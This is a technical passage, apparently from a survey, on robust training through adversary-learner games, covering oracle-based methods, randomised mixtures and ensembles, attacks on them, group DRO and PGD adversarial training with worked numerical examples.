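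More rounds helped, with diminishing returns. The adversary's weights moved from equal shares to a stable distribution that was much the same in every run. Chen and colleagues also tried a larger step, about 0.56 instead of 0.12 at T = 50, which reached the stable distribution sooner and gave lower losses. This is consistent with the regret bound above, which is tightest at a step of about 0.47 for four losses and 50 rounds.

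### Choosing whom to influence

In the paper's other experiment, the oracle has a proven guarantee. The task is to choose a few people in a network, called seeds, so that a message they start reaches as many others as possible. The designer doesn't know which connections will carry the message, so the list contains m possible graphs, and the adversary puts weight on the graphs where the chosen seeds reach few people. The oracle is a greedy algorithm that repeatedly adds the person who most increases the weighted average reach. By a classical theorem, it achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible weighted average reach, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP.

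Chen and colleagues used a graph of votes among 7,115 Wikipedia users and an artificial graph of 100 nodes, all connected to each other. They made each possible graph by keeping each connection with a probability of 1% or 1.5%. The table shows the expected number of nodes reached in the worst graph after 200 rounds.

| Method | Wikipedia, 10 seeds | Wikipedia, 3 seeds | Complete, 2 seeds | Complete, 4 seeds |
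|---|---|---|---|---|
| A greedy choice for each graph, mixed evenly | 56.6 | 35.8 | 19.8 | 11.3 |
| One greedy choice for the average graph | 82.3 | 46.6 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Greedy choices for randomly shifted weights | 83.4 | 48.9 | 22.0 | 10.1 |
| Greedy choices for the adversary's weights | 94.3 | 66.4 | 36.3 | 17.9 |

The randomly shifted weights were, on average, as far from equal as the adversary's weights, so the gain over that baseline comes from where the adversary puts the weight and not just from having a varied mixture. On the complete graph with two seeds, the single seed set chosen for the average graph reached only about three nodes in the worst of the 50 possible graphs. A mixture avoids this because no one graph is bad for every seed set in the mixture.

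### Testing the assumptions

For neural networks, Chen and colleagues assume that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, acts as the oracle, but nobody has proved that it does. A conference reviewer of their paper objected that building such an oracle is what makes non-convex problems hard, so the method does not tackle non-convexity. The objection is right about the theory. The method reduces robust training to ordinary training, which is useful if ordinary training works well, but the theorem does not show that it does.

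A designer can check the oracle by scoring all the trained models under each round's weights. If this round's model has a weighted loss of 0.3 and an earlier model scores 0.2 under the same weights, then α is at least 1.5. Passing this check doesn't prove the oracle is good, since a better network may exist that no run has found. The designer doesn't need α to know how well the mixture does on the list, because the worst-case loss is the largest of m averages measured on test data. But the designer still doesn't know how much better another mixture could have been.

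The multiplicative assumption is awkward for large networks because if some network can reach a loss of exactly zero, the oracle must too, whatever α is. An additive error is more realistic, and Chen and colleagues note that their results extend to it. If the oracle always comes within δ of the lowest weighted loss, the same proof gives a bound of v + δ + √(2 ln m / T).

The theorem also requires losses between 0 and 1, but cross-entropy has no upper limit and reached 28.35 in the digit experiment. A designer could cap it at 10, which treats any probability below 0.000045 as 0.000045, and then divide by 10. This makes the error term ten times as large in the original units, or about 2.35 with four losses and 50 rounds. A network that gives every digit a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.30, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful about the digit experiment, even with a perfect oracle. The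 evidence that the method works on neural networks comes from the measured losses.

### From a list to a continuous set

The adversary may also choose from a continuous set, such as every combination of friction and mass within given limits. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues extend the method to convex sets on which the payoff is concave in the adversary's choice, so the payoff has no separate peaks. The adversary adds up the gradients of its past payoffs, multiplies the sum by a step size and moves to the point in the set nearest the result. The learner still calls the training oracle on the adversary's current choice. If the payoff changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the error term is R√(2/T), where R is the length of the longest vector in the set.

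A finite list is a special case, because the payoff is linear in the weights. But multiplicative weights are better for long lists. The gradient with respect to the weights is the vector of all m losses, whose length can reach √m. The error term of the gradient rule therefore grows with √m instead of √(ln m), which makes it twelve times as large for 1,000 losses.

For many useful sets, the payoff isn't concave. The effect of a pixel change or a simulator setting on a network's loss can have many peaks, in which case gradient steps no longer guarantee low regret. Suggala and Netrapalli (2019), in *Online Non-Convex Learning*, proved that no deterministic rule can guarantee it either. In their example, a player picks a point between −D and D. The opponent can predict a deterministic choice, so it places a narrow peak of loss, D/2 high, on that point. The player loses D/2 every round, while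 some fixed point would have lost at most D/4 on average, so the average regret is at least D/4.

Choosing at random stops the opponent from centring the peak. Multiplicative weights avoid the problem on a list by spreading weight over all the options, but no program can store a weight for every point in a continuous set. Follow-the-perturbed-leader instead draws one point per round. The player adds a random linear term to its total payoff from past rounds and uses an optimisation oracle to find the point with the highest sum. More noise makes the choices change less from round to round, which protects the player from unexpected payoffs, but it also makes each choice worse.

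*Learning in Non-convex Games with an Optimization Oracle* (Agarwal, Gonen and Hazan, 2019) proved that this rule works for non-convex losses, with average regret falling as 1/T^(1/3). Suggala and Netrapalli improved the rate to 1/√T, the best possible. Ignoring constants and dimension, reaching an average regret of 0.05 takes 400 rounds at the faster rate and 8,000 at the slower one. The faster rate requires an oracle whose errors also shrink as T grows, whereas the theorem of Chen and colleagues allows a fixed α but gives a weaker bound.

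Dimension is the larger obstacle. Suggala and Netrapalli's bound grows as d^(3/2), where d is the number of quantities the player chooses, so the number of rounds needed grows as d³. This factor is 125 for an adversary that sets five simulator parameters and 10¹⁸ for a player that chooses a million network weights. The perturbed leader is therefore plausible for an adversary with a few settings, but its guarantee requires too many rounds to be useful for a learner that chooses all the weights of a network.

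### Which rules can play against each other

Pokutta and Xu call a no-regret rule weak if its regret bound fails when the opponent can see the current random draw, and strong if the bound still holds. Gradient steps on a convex loss are strong because they involve no draw. The perturbed-leader rule is weak. Multiplicative weights are strong if the opponent receives the whole set of weights, but weak if the player uses them to draw a single loss.

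They prove that two arrangements are sound:

- **One strong rule against an optimisation oracle.** The oracle may respond to the other player's current move. The distance from the optimum is at most the strong rule's average regret. The method of Chen and colleagues belongs here, with the adversary using the strong rule and the learner using the training oracle.
- **Two weak rules moving at the same time.** Each player sees only the past rounds. The distance from the optimum is at most the sum of the two average regrets. When the loss is not convex in the model, the output is again the mixture of all the learner's models.

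It is unsafe to combine a perturbed-leader adversary with a learner that trains on the adversary's latest draw, because the adversary's regret bound assumes that the learner can't see that draw. Pokutta and Xu's counterexample uses this combination. The designer can instead make the learner move at the same time as the adversary, but then the learner needs its own no-regret rule, and for a large network the only available guarantee is vacuous. Alternatively, the adversary can make many draws per round and the learner can train on all of them, which approximates a response to the whole distribution.

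*Follow the Perturbed Leader* (Suggala and Netrapalli, 2020) also uses many draws per round. Both players use the perturbed leader, include a guess of the opponent's next move, and play all their draws as a mixture. For smooth games, T oracle calls still give an accuracy of about 1/√T, but the calls fit into √T rounds, each with √T calls that can run in parallel. With 10,000 calls, that means 100 rounds of 100 simultaneous optimisations. The total computation is no lower, but with enough machines it finishes much sooner.

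*From Non-Convex to Strongly Convex* (2026) replaces the single noise level in Suggala and Netrapalli's 2019 method with a schedule of noise levels that adapts to how curved the losses turn out to be. It keeps the same kind of approximate optimisation oracle.

### Oracle-based methods in 2026

*Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) uses almost the same algorithm as Chen and colleagues, but to find recourse, which is advice on what a person could change to reverse an unfavourable decision, such as a refused loan. Several models may fit the data equally well and still disagree about whether a given change is enough. The adversary therefore uses multiplicative weights to shift probability towards the models on which the current advice does worst, and an approximate oracle finds new advice for the weighted models. As in the 2017 theorem, the oracle's error is measured against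 the global optimum. The assumption about this error is far easier to check here because the oracle optimises a recommendation for one person rather than the weights of a network, and the designer may be able to prove a bound on the error or obtain a certificate from the optimiser.

Two other papers reverse the roles. In *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets* (2026), the learner follows a no-regret rule, and the adversary calls an oracle that finds a nearly worst distribution within a given transport distance of the data, such as a Wasserstein distance. The gap from the optimum then depends only on the learner's regret and the oracle's error. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Online Learning* (2026) applies this scheme to data that arrive one observation at a time, so the centre of the uncertainty set keeps moving. Its learner takes a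 single subgradient step per round, which requires much less computation than a full training run. However, the standard regret bounds for such steps require a loss that is convex in the model, so they do not apply to the weights of a neural network.

*Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) also gives the learner an oracle, but a weaker one that only has to fit a classifier to a sample with weighted labels. In each round, the algorithm mixes the new classifier into the current mixture using online Frank-Wolfe. Its total regret over T rounds grows as T^(3/4), so the average falls only as 1/T^(1/4). Ignoring constants, an average regret of 0.05 would take 160,000 rounds, against 400 at the rate of multiplicative weights. That many rounds may be acceptable for simple classifiers that can be fit in a fraction of a second, but not when each oracle call trains a deep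 network.

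## Deploying one model or a mixture of models

Chen and colleagues bound the expected loss of a model drawn at random from all those their method trains. But most users want one model that always gives the same answer. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) says that a classifier used for critical decisions should always give the same input the same label. If a lender used a mixture, two applicants with identical records could get different answers.

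### The gap between a mixture and its members

With more than two conditions, a mixture can beat its members by far more than it does in the three-model table. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) gives an example with k conditions and k models, in which each model is always wrong under one condition and always right under the others. With k = 100, an even mixture has an expected error of 1% under every condition. But if a user draws one model and keeps it, that model is always wrong under one of the conditions.

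In general, if there are k conditions and the mixture's worst-case expected error is e, a single model drawn from the mixture has at least an even chance of a worst-case error no higher than 2ke. With four conditions and an e of 5%, that bound is 40%. With two classes, a majority vote has a better guarantee. The vote is wrong only when at least half of the models are wrong, so its error under any condition is at most twice the mixture's, or 10% in this example.

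Some mixtures contain a good single model. In the experiment on spreading a message through a network, Chen and colleagues compared the best single set of seeds from each run with the whole mixture. The single set had 99.5% of the mixture's worst-case reach on the Wikipedia graph with ten seeds, but only 51% on the complete graph with four. With two seeds, they could check all 4,950 possible pairs, and the best pair from a run averaged 73% of the highest worst-case reach that any pair achieved. Scoring every model in the mixture under every condition takes little computation compared with training, so it is worth doing before deploying anything more complicated.

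### Why a good single model is hard to find

Chen and colleagues proved that finding a near-optimal single solution is NP-hard, even with a perfect oracle and linear losses. An efficient algorithm for this task would also efficiently solve set packing, the problem of deciding whether a collection of sets contains k sets, no two of which share an element. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for set packing, and none exists unless P = NP.

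The proof turns set packing into a robust choice. Suppose the sets contain m elements in all, with k below m/4. There is one loss for each element, and the learner has to choose k items, whose losses add up. The items are as follows:

- For each set, there is one item that adds 2/m to the loss of every element in the set and 1/(km) to the loss of every other element.
- For each element, there are k decoys. A decoy adds 1/k to the loss of its own element and nothing to the others.

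For any weights, the oracle can easily minimize the weighted loss by choosing the k decoys of the element with the lowest weight. The resulting weighted loss is at most 1/m. But this choice has a loss of 1 on the element itself, so it is a terrible single solution.

To find a good single solution, the learner has to solve the packing problem. If k of the sets are disjoint, each element is in at most one of them, and choosing their items gives a worst-case loss below 3/m. If no k sets are disjoint, every choice has a worst-case loss of at least 4/m, because it contains either a decoy, which adds 1/k, or two sets that share an element. An algorithm that always came within 1/m of the optimum could tell these cases apart. (The theorem states a tolerance of k/m, but the proof supports only 1/m.)

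With 12 elements and k = 2, for example, two disjoint sets give a worst-case loss of 0.21, two overlapping sets give at least 0.33, and two decoys of the same element give 1. An even mixture of the 12 matching pairs of decoys has an expected loss of 0.08 on every element, which is lower than the worst-case loss of any single choice. The oracle finds the mixture's members without solving the packing problem.

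Larsen and colleagues proved a similar result for classifiers. They start from the problem of assigning a plus or minus to each column of a table of zeros and ones so that, in every row, the columns containing a one split evenly between plus and minus. Each column becomes an input, and each row becomes two data distributions over the inputs that have a one in that row, one with every label positive and the other with every label negative. A classifier's error rates on a row's two distributions add up to 1, so its worst-case error is at least ½, and it equals ½ only if the classifier splits every row evenly. Tossing a fair coin for each input gives an expected error of ½ on every distribution without having to find such a split.

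It is NP-hard to distinguish tables that have an even split from tables that are far from having one. This holds even if the learner knows all the distributions and can easily find the best classifier for any weighting of them. It also holds for classifiers that combine many others, so under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient voting scheme can always match the best single classifier to within a small tolerance.

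The proof depends on inputs whose correct label changes from one distribution to another. If an input's label follows the same rule under every distribution, Larsen and colleagues can efficiently turn a mixture into one deterministic classifier, at least for two classes and a finite set of inputs. For each input, they draw one model from the mixture and always use its answer. Under each distribution, good and bad draws tend to cancel out over many inputs. They may not cancel if a few inputs have much of the probability, so the algorithm first samples the distributions to find inputs where a single draw could have a large effect. Corrupted digits satisfy the condition on labels, since a seven on a checkerboard is still labeled seven. However, the resulting classifier needs the models in the mixture to compute its answers, so it saves no memory.

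### Averaging predictions

A simpler solution is to average the outputs of all T models, as in the digit experiment's ensemble. For losses that are convex in the prediction, which include squared error as well as cross-entropy, the ensemble keeps the mixture's guarantee because of Jensen's inequality: a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function's values. For models h₁, …, h_T, an input z and its label y, this gives

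ℓ((h₁(z) + … + h_T(z)) / T, y) ≤ (ℓ(h₁(z), y) + … + ℓ(h_T(z), y)) / T

When averaged over the data for one condition, the left side of the inequality is the ensemble's loss and the right side is the mixture's expected loss. The inequality holds for every condition, so it also holds for the worst case. The loss would need to be convex in the networks' weights only if the user averaged the weights themselves to get one network of the original size.

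Suppose model A gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 under condition 1 and 0.2 under condition 2, while model B does the reverse. Each has a worst-case cross-entropy of 1.61. An even mixture, which picks A or B at random with equal probability, has an expected loss of 0.92 under both conditions. An ensemble that averages their probabilities gives the correct class 0.5 under both, for a loss of 0.69.

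This guarantee covers the loss but not the number of errors. Suppose there are two classes, and three models assign probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 to the correct one. A model drawn at random is right two times in three. The average probability is 0.43, so the ensemble is wrong, even though its cross-entropy of 0.84 is lower than the mixture's 1.11.

The ensemble also needs more computation. The digit experiment used 50 networks of about 0.8 million weights each, so the ensemble has about 40 million weights and evaluates all 50 networks for every prediction. A mixture needs the same storage but evaluates only one network per input. Fifty copies of a model with a billion two-byte weights take up 100 gigabytes.

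### The case for randomising against input attacks

If the loss is convex, Jensen's inequality also applies at any input an attacker has perturbed, and the ensemble's loss there is at most the mixture's expected loss. The ensemble's maximum loss over perturbations is then at most the mixture's maximum expected loss. The case for randomising therefore depends on using the 0-1 loss, which counts errors and is not convex.

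Pinot and colleagues make this case for an attacker who pays a small penalty for altering inputs. Their game has no deterministic equilibrium, so adapting a classifier to the best attack only makes a different attack the best one. They also proved that mixing any deterministic classifier with a best response to its optimal attack improves on the original, provided the original is used with high enough probability. In their illustration, eight attacks succeed against the original classifier. Adversarial training blocks five of them but exposes four other points, so seven attacks succeed. An even mixture halves the success rate of six of the original attacks and creates three new ones that work half the time, so an average of 6.5 attacks succeed.

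Meunier and colleagues prove that when both players randomise, the duality gap, which is the difference that the order of play makes, is zero. The attacker needs randomness only if it commits first, because against a known mixture some fixed perturbation of each input is always optimal. In their example with inputs on a line, an attacker who always pushes the inputs at 0 to the same side lets the classifier reduce its error from 75% to 50%, while an attacker who picks the side by coin toss keeps the error at 75%. The classifier doesn't need to randomise if the classes are far enough apart, because an optimal deterministic classifier then exists.

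Pinot and colleagues built a mixture of two networks. They trained the first on attacked images, as in standard adversarial training, and the second on images altered to fool the first. The mixture used the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. On CIFAR-10, under a gradient attack at 8/255, the mixture was 55% accurate, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. On unaltered images, it was 80% accurate, compared with 83% for adversarial training alone.

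Meunier and colleagues trained all the networks in a mixture against attacks on the mixture as a whole, adjusting the probabilities during training. This improved accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 by only slightly more than one percentage point. Training took about four times as long as ordinary adversarial training when the mixture had two networks, and twelve times as long when it had four.

In *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) update every network's weights and the mixture's probabilities in each round. Their attacker adds noise to its gradient steps so that it samples from many damaging perturbations instead of settling on one. They proved that an idealised version, which runs in continuous time and allows any distribution over networks, converges to an equilibrium with an error that falls as 1/T, where T is the time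 it has run. The proof doesn't cover the practical algorithm, which takes discrete steps with a few networks.

### How attackers defeat a mixture

The large gain that Pinot and colleagues reported did not hold under a better attack. Their attack followed the gradient of the average loss over the two networks. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, explain why this can fail. Suppose an attacker can move an input by a distance of 1, and two linear classifiers have decision boundaries 0.9 away from the input in perpendicular directions. A full step in either direction fools one classifier, so it fools an even mixture half the time. The gradient of the average loss points diagonally between the two directions, and a full step along it covers only 0.71 in each, which fools neither classifier.

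Their own attack, ARC, perturbs the input toward the nearest decision boundary of each network in turn, keeping each new perturbation if the mixture's expected accuracy does not rise. They trained mixtures by the method of Pinot and colleagues and tested them on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. Mixtures of ResNet-20, a small network, had 61.1% accuracy under the attack on the average loss but 40.7% under ARC. A single adversarially trained network had 45.7% accuracy under a standard gradient attack.

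The mixture was also worse than the single network for every other architecture and dataset tested. Accuracy under ARC was highest when the adversarially trained network was chosen with probability 1, which means not using a mixture. Ten random restarts raised the average loss the older attack reached, but the mixture's measured accuracy also rose slightly, to 63.0%. The problem was therefore the attack's objective rather than too little searching.

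These results show that the training method didn't achieve the improvement that the theorem of Pinot and colleagues allows. They don't contradict the theorem, which assumes an optimal attack and an exact best response. Meunier and colleagues also measured their one-point gain with gradient attacks adapted to mixtures, and a gain that small could disappear under ARC. The attacks have kept improving. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) lists another attack, which averages the networks' predicted probabilities before computing the loss, and proposes a version of ARC that visits the networks in random order.

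An attacker can also submit the same input repeatedly until a vulnerable model is drawn. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, point out that if a random classifier is right with probability p on each try, it is right N times in a row with probability p^N. If a perturbation fools only one network, and that network is drawn 20% of the time, the perturbation has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. With unlimited tries, the attacker needs to fool only one network that has a nonzero probability of being drawn. Fixing the draw for each input, as Larsen and colleagues do, prevents an attacker from getting a new draw by resubmitting an identical image, but changing one pixel can produce one.

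The user can instead fix the random choices in advance and take a majority vote of the resulting predictions, as *Distributional Adversarial Loss* proposes for classifiers that use random noise. Lucas and colleagues tested several published defences with fixed noise and concluded that randomness was not what made the defences robust. Their results were less clear for DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed pattern and 83% with two alternating patterns. Alternating between three patterns matched the accuracy with fresh noise.

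### One network with reweighted groups

In practice, many designers avoid the mixture by training one network continuously while the adversary changes the weights. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, do this for a list of groups within the training data, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Each step goes as follows:

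1. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × the example's loss), then rescale all the weights to sum to 1.
3. Take one gradient step on the example's loss, multiplied by the group's new weight.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 2 and 0.5. With η = 0.01, the weights are about 0.82 and 0.18 after 100 visits to each group. The adversary still uses multiplicative weights, but the learner takes one small step where Chen and colleagues would train a whole network. The total training time is within 5% of that of ordinary training.

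This approach has a weaker guarantee. Sagawa and colleagues proved that the average of the parameters over all T steps approaches the optimum at a rate of 1/√T, but only for convex losses. For non-convex losses, they give a counterexample, with the same losses as the three-model table, in which fully minimising a weighted loss never leads to the best single model. Under some regularity conditions, though, the best model is a stationary point of the weighted loss for some choice of weights, meaning the gradient there is zero. Small gradient steps could therefore stop at a model like C, but they aren't guaranteed to.

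Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three datasets in which a misleading clue usually predicts the label. In Waterbirds, water birds usually appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show them on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise hair colour, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge how two sentences are related, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. The table shows accuracy on the worst group of test examples. For the first three columns, they tuned the stopping time and the regularisation, which limits how closely a network fits its training data.

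| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO | Group DRO, default regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 76.9% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 66.4% |

Equal sampling accounts for most of the gain on the two image datasets, where the adversary adds 3.4 and 5.6 points. On MultiNLI, equal sampling is slightly worse than ordinary training, and the adversary's changing weights add 13 points. Tuned group DRO had 1.4 to 3.5 points lower average accuracy than ordinary training. The networks, ResNet50 and BERT, were standard in 2019 but are small by current standards.

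The last column shows why regularisation matters. A large network can fit every training example, so its training loss is close to zero on all groups and the adversary's reweighting has little effect. On CelebA with default settings, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 100% in training but only 41.1% on test data. Sagawa and colleagues then made the penalty on large weights 1,000 times stronger, so the network could no longer fit every example. With this penalty, ordinary training scored only 37.8% on the rare group, while group DRO scored 86.7%. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty did not help, but stopping training early did.

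Small groups can still have a much larger gap between training and test performance. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a constant chosen on validation data. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the smallest Waterbirds group. In the runs with a strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. The method needs a group label for every training example, and the adversary can't give weight to a group that is missing from the list.

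## Perturbing inputs with gradient steps

In group DRO, the adversary and the learner each change a little at every step. Adversarial training, the usual defence against small changes to inputs, uses a more thorough adversary that searches for a new damaging perturbation of every image each time the learner trains on it. Most researchers call this search projected gradient descent (PGD). Cevher (2023) points out in *Lecture 11* that the name is a misnomer, because the adversary ascends the loss and usually follows only the signs of the gradient.

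### The training loop

Mądry and colleagues repeat these steps throughout training:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images.
2. Start each image's perturbation at a random point inside the norm ball.
3. Compute the slope of the loss with respect to every pixel. Raise a pixel by a fixed step if its slope is positive and lower it by the same step if the slope is negative.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit.
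5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the adversary has taken K steps.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss on the perturbed images with respect to the weights, and take one small step down it.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used an ε of 8 levels, a step of 2 levels and K = 7. The table shows one update of three pixels with these settings.

| Original value | Offset before | Slope of the loss | Offset after the step | Offset after clipping | New value |
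|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | +7 | +0.03 | +9 | +8 | 128 |
| 60 | −3 | −0.0002 | −5 | −5 | 55 |
| 200 | +1 | −0.01 | −1 | −1 | 199 |

Multiplying each slope by the distance its pixel moved and adding the results gives an estimated rise in the loss of about 0.05. The second pixel moves 2 levels although its slope is tiny. If the steps were proportional to the slopes and the first pixel moved by 2, the second would move by only 0.01. Among all moves that change no pixel by more than 2 levels, the signed step raises the loss the most, to first order. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) explain in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* that raw gradients at the original images are usually too small for efficient progress.

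The steepest step depends on the norm. To train against three norm balls at once, Maini and colleagues try one step of each kind, keep the one that gives the highest loss, and continue from there. On CIFAR-10, their network classified 47.0% of images correctly when the attacker could choose any of the three balls. Simpler ways of combining separate attacks reached at most 40.6%.

### A thorough adversary and a gradual learner

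In the method of Chen and colleagues, the adversary shifts its weights a little each round, and the learner trains a whole new model in response. In PGD training, the adversary instead approximates a best response to the current network, and the learner takes one small step. The adversary also retains nothing from earlier rounds, since it starts from a new random point every time.

This is closer to Freund and Schapire's original arrangement, in which the learner follows a no-regret rule and its opponent best-responds. If the loss were convex in the weights, gradient steps would be a no-regret rule, and the average of the weights over all rounds would have a guarantee. This argument fails for a neural network because the loss isn't convex and the adversary may miss the worst perturbation.

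The search does seem consistent, however. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers, although the perturbations were far apart and nearly at right angles to one another. A much worse perturbation could still exist, but these searches didn't find one.

### Choosing the settings

The step size and K should together let the adversary cross most of the ball. Seven steps of 2 levels cover 14 levels, almost the full 16 between opposite edges of the range. For handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with an ε of 0.3, which is enough to get from the centre to any edge but not always from one edge to the opposite one. They saw no benefit in restarting the search several times per batch, because each image gets a new starting point each time it comes up.

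To check whether K is large enough, a designer can measure how much the loss could still rise within the ball if the current slopes stayed the same. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) uses this quantity as a convergence criterion. If the slopes in the table still held after the update, the first pixel would add nothing because it is already at its limit. The third could move another 7 levels at a slope of 0.01, adding 0.07. The paper's training method stops each search when the criterion falls below a threshold. It lowers the threshold as training goes on, so the network trains on weaker attacks early and stronger ones later.

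Each step of the search needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and so does the weight update, so training with K search steps takes up to K + 1 times the computation of ordinary training. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) timed more than twenty methods on the same small network, ResNet-18. A hundred epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10 took 116 minutes with PGD and 33 minutes with a one-step adversary.

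The learner's step also needs tuning. In *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* (2022), Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues found that weight gradients are larger and more variable in adversarial training than in ordinary training, which slows stochastic gradient descent with momentum, the usual optimiser. Pan and Yao still use that optimiser, with batches of 128 images and a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and follows a fixed schedule.

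Mianjy and Arora's results suggest that training with the budget ε expected in use is a reasonable default. To choose when to stop, Pan and Yao set aside 1,000 training images, attack them with ten PGD steps during training, and keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the attacked images. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error for 1,000 images is 1.6 percentage points, so this check easily detects a collapse but can't distinguish two nearly equal checkpoints.

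The final test should use more steps than training did, because a longer search can find errors that the training attack misses.

### Why the descent step seemed sound

The learner treats each perturbation as fixed when it updates the weights, and the usual justification is Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s. Write L(w, δ) for the loss at weights w under perturbation δ, and φ(w) for the highest value of L(w, δ) over all permitted δ. The theorem gives the slope of φ when the weights move in a direction h:

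slope of φ along h = max over the worst δ of h · ∇L(w, δ)

Here ∇L is the gradient with respect to the weights, and the maximum is over all perturbations that tie for the highest loss. The theorem requires L and this gradient to be continuous and the set of perturbations to be closed and bounded. If only one perturbation gives the highest loss, φ has an ordinary gradient, equal to ∇L at that perturbation, and the learner's update is sound.

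Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion, that a step against ∇L at any worst perturbation lowers φ if ∇L isn't zero there. They showed that φ rises along ∇L and inferred that it falls in the opposite direction. That inference works for a smooth function, but a maximum of several functions can have a kink from which it rises in both directions. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample.

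Cevher, a co-author of that paper, illustrates the error with a single weight w and a loss of wδ, where δ can be anything from −1 to 1. The worst-case loss is |w|. At w = 0, every δ gives the same loss, so δ = 1 is a worst case, and the gradient there is 1. A step against this gradient makes w negative, the adversary switches to δ = −1, and the worst-case loss rises. The learner has not missed an improvement in this example, because w = 0 was already the best choice.

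With two weights, it can miss one. Suppose perturbations A and B tie for the highest loss, with gradients (1, 0) and (−2, 1). The change in each loss is the dot product of its gradient with the move.

| Move of the weights | Change in loss under A | Change in loss under B | Change in worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, 0), against A's gradient | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| (0.2, −0.1), against B's gradient | +0.2 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
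| (0.05, −0.05), against their average | +0.05 | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| (−0.1, −0.3) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Training against either perturbation alone makes the network worse against the other, and training equally against both also fails. A smaller learning rate doesn't help, because it shrinks all the changes by the same proportion. The last move, however, lowers both losses.

Exact ties may be rare in a real network, but near ties cause similar trouble. If A's loss is higher than B's by 0.01, a step of length s against A's gradient lowers the worst-case loss only if s is below 0.005. Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 searches that ended at very different perturbations with similar losses, which suggests that near ties are common. Cevher showed the same pattern in a seminar on the work of Robey and colleagues.

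An inexact search is also a problem because, as Maini and colleagues acknowledge, Danskin's theorem doesn't strictly apply unless the adversary finds the true maximum. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example with one weight, one input at 0 with a target of 0, and squared loss. The network multiplies the input by its weight and applies ReLU, which replaces negative results with 0. With a weight of 1, the worst permitted input is 1, where the loss is 1 and its gradient with respect to the weight is 2. But a search that starts at 0 stays there because the gradient with respect to the input is 0. The learner's gradient is also 0 at that point, so the weight doesn't change either. A random start helps only if the starting input is positive.

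### Combining several perturbations

Latorre and colleagues proposed a corrected step, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). The learner collects several damaging perturbations for the same example and computes the weight gradient at each. It then looks for the best weighted combination of these gradients, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains. For A and B, the best weights are 0.7 and 0.3, which give (0.1, 0.3), the shortest vector that any weighted average of the two gradients can produce. The last move in the table is a step in the opposite direction. Each perturbation requires its own search and its own weight gradient.

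On CIFAR-10, DDi raised robust accuracy faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. The networks in these experiments had smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using statistics of the current batch. Latorre and colleagues admit that PGD still did better on networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, which are standard in practice, and that current theory can't explain why.

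Cevher remarks that the lack of guaranteed descent doesn't seem to matter in practice. The example with A and B suggests one reason. Suppose the learner always steps against whichever perturbation is currently worse, moving by 0.1 times its gradient and starting with A. The worst-case loss goes up at first, but after ten steps the learner has trained against A seven times and against B three times. Its total movement is (−0.1, −0.3), and both losses are 0.1 lower. So a run of steps can lower the worst-case loss even if a single step raises it, provided the adversary keeps finding the worse perturbation. The losses in this example are linear, so the calculation proves nothing about real networks, but it is consistent with the steady fall in training loss that Mądry and colleagues observed.

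### Sudden collapse with one-step attacks

The adversary that needs the least computation takes one signed gradient step of size ε, which is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Mądry and colleagues showed in 2017 that training against this adversary can fail badly. The table gives the accuracy of their larger CIFAR-10 network after three kinds of training.

| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM attack | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
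|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

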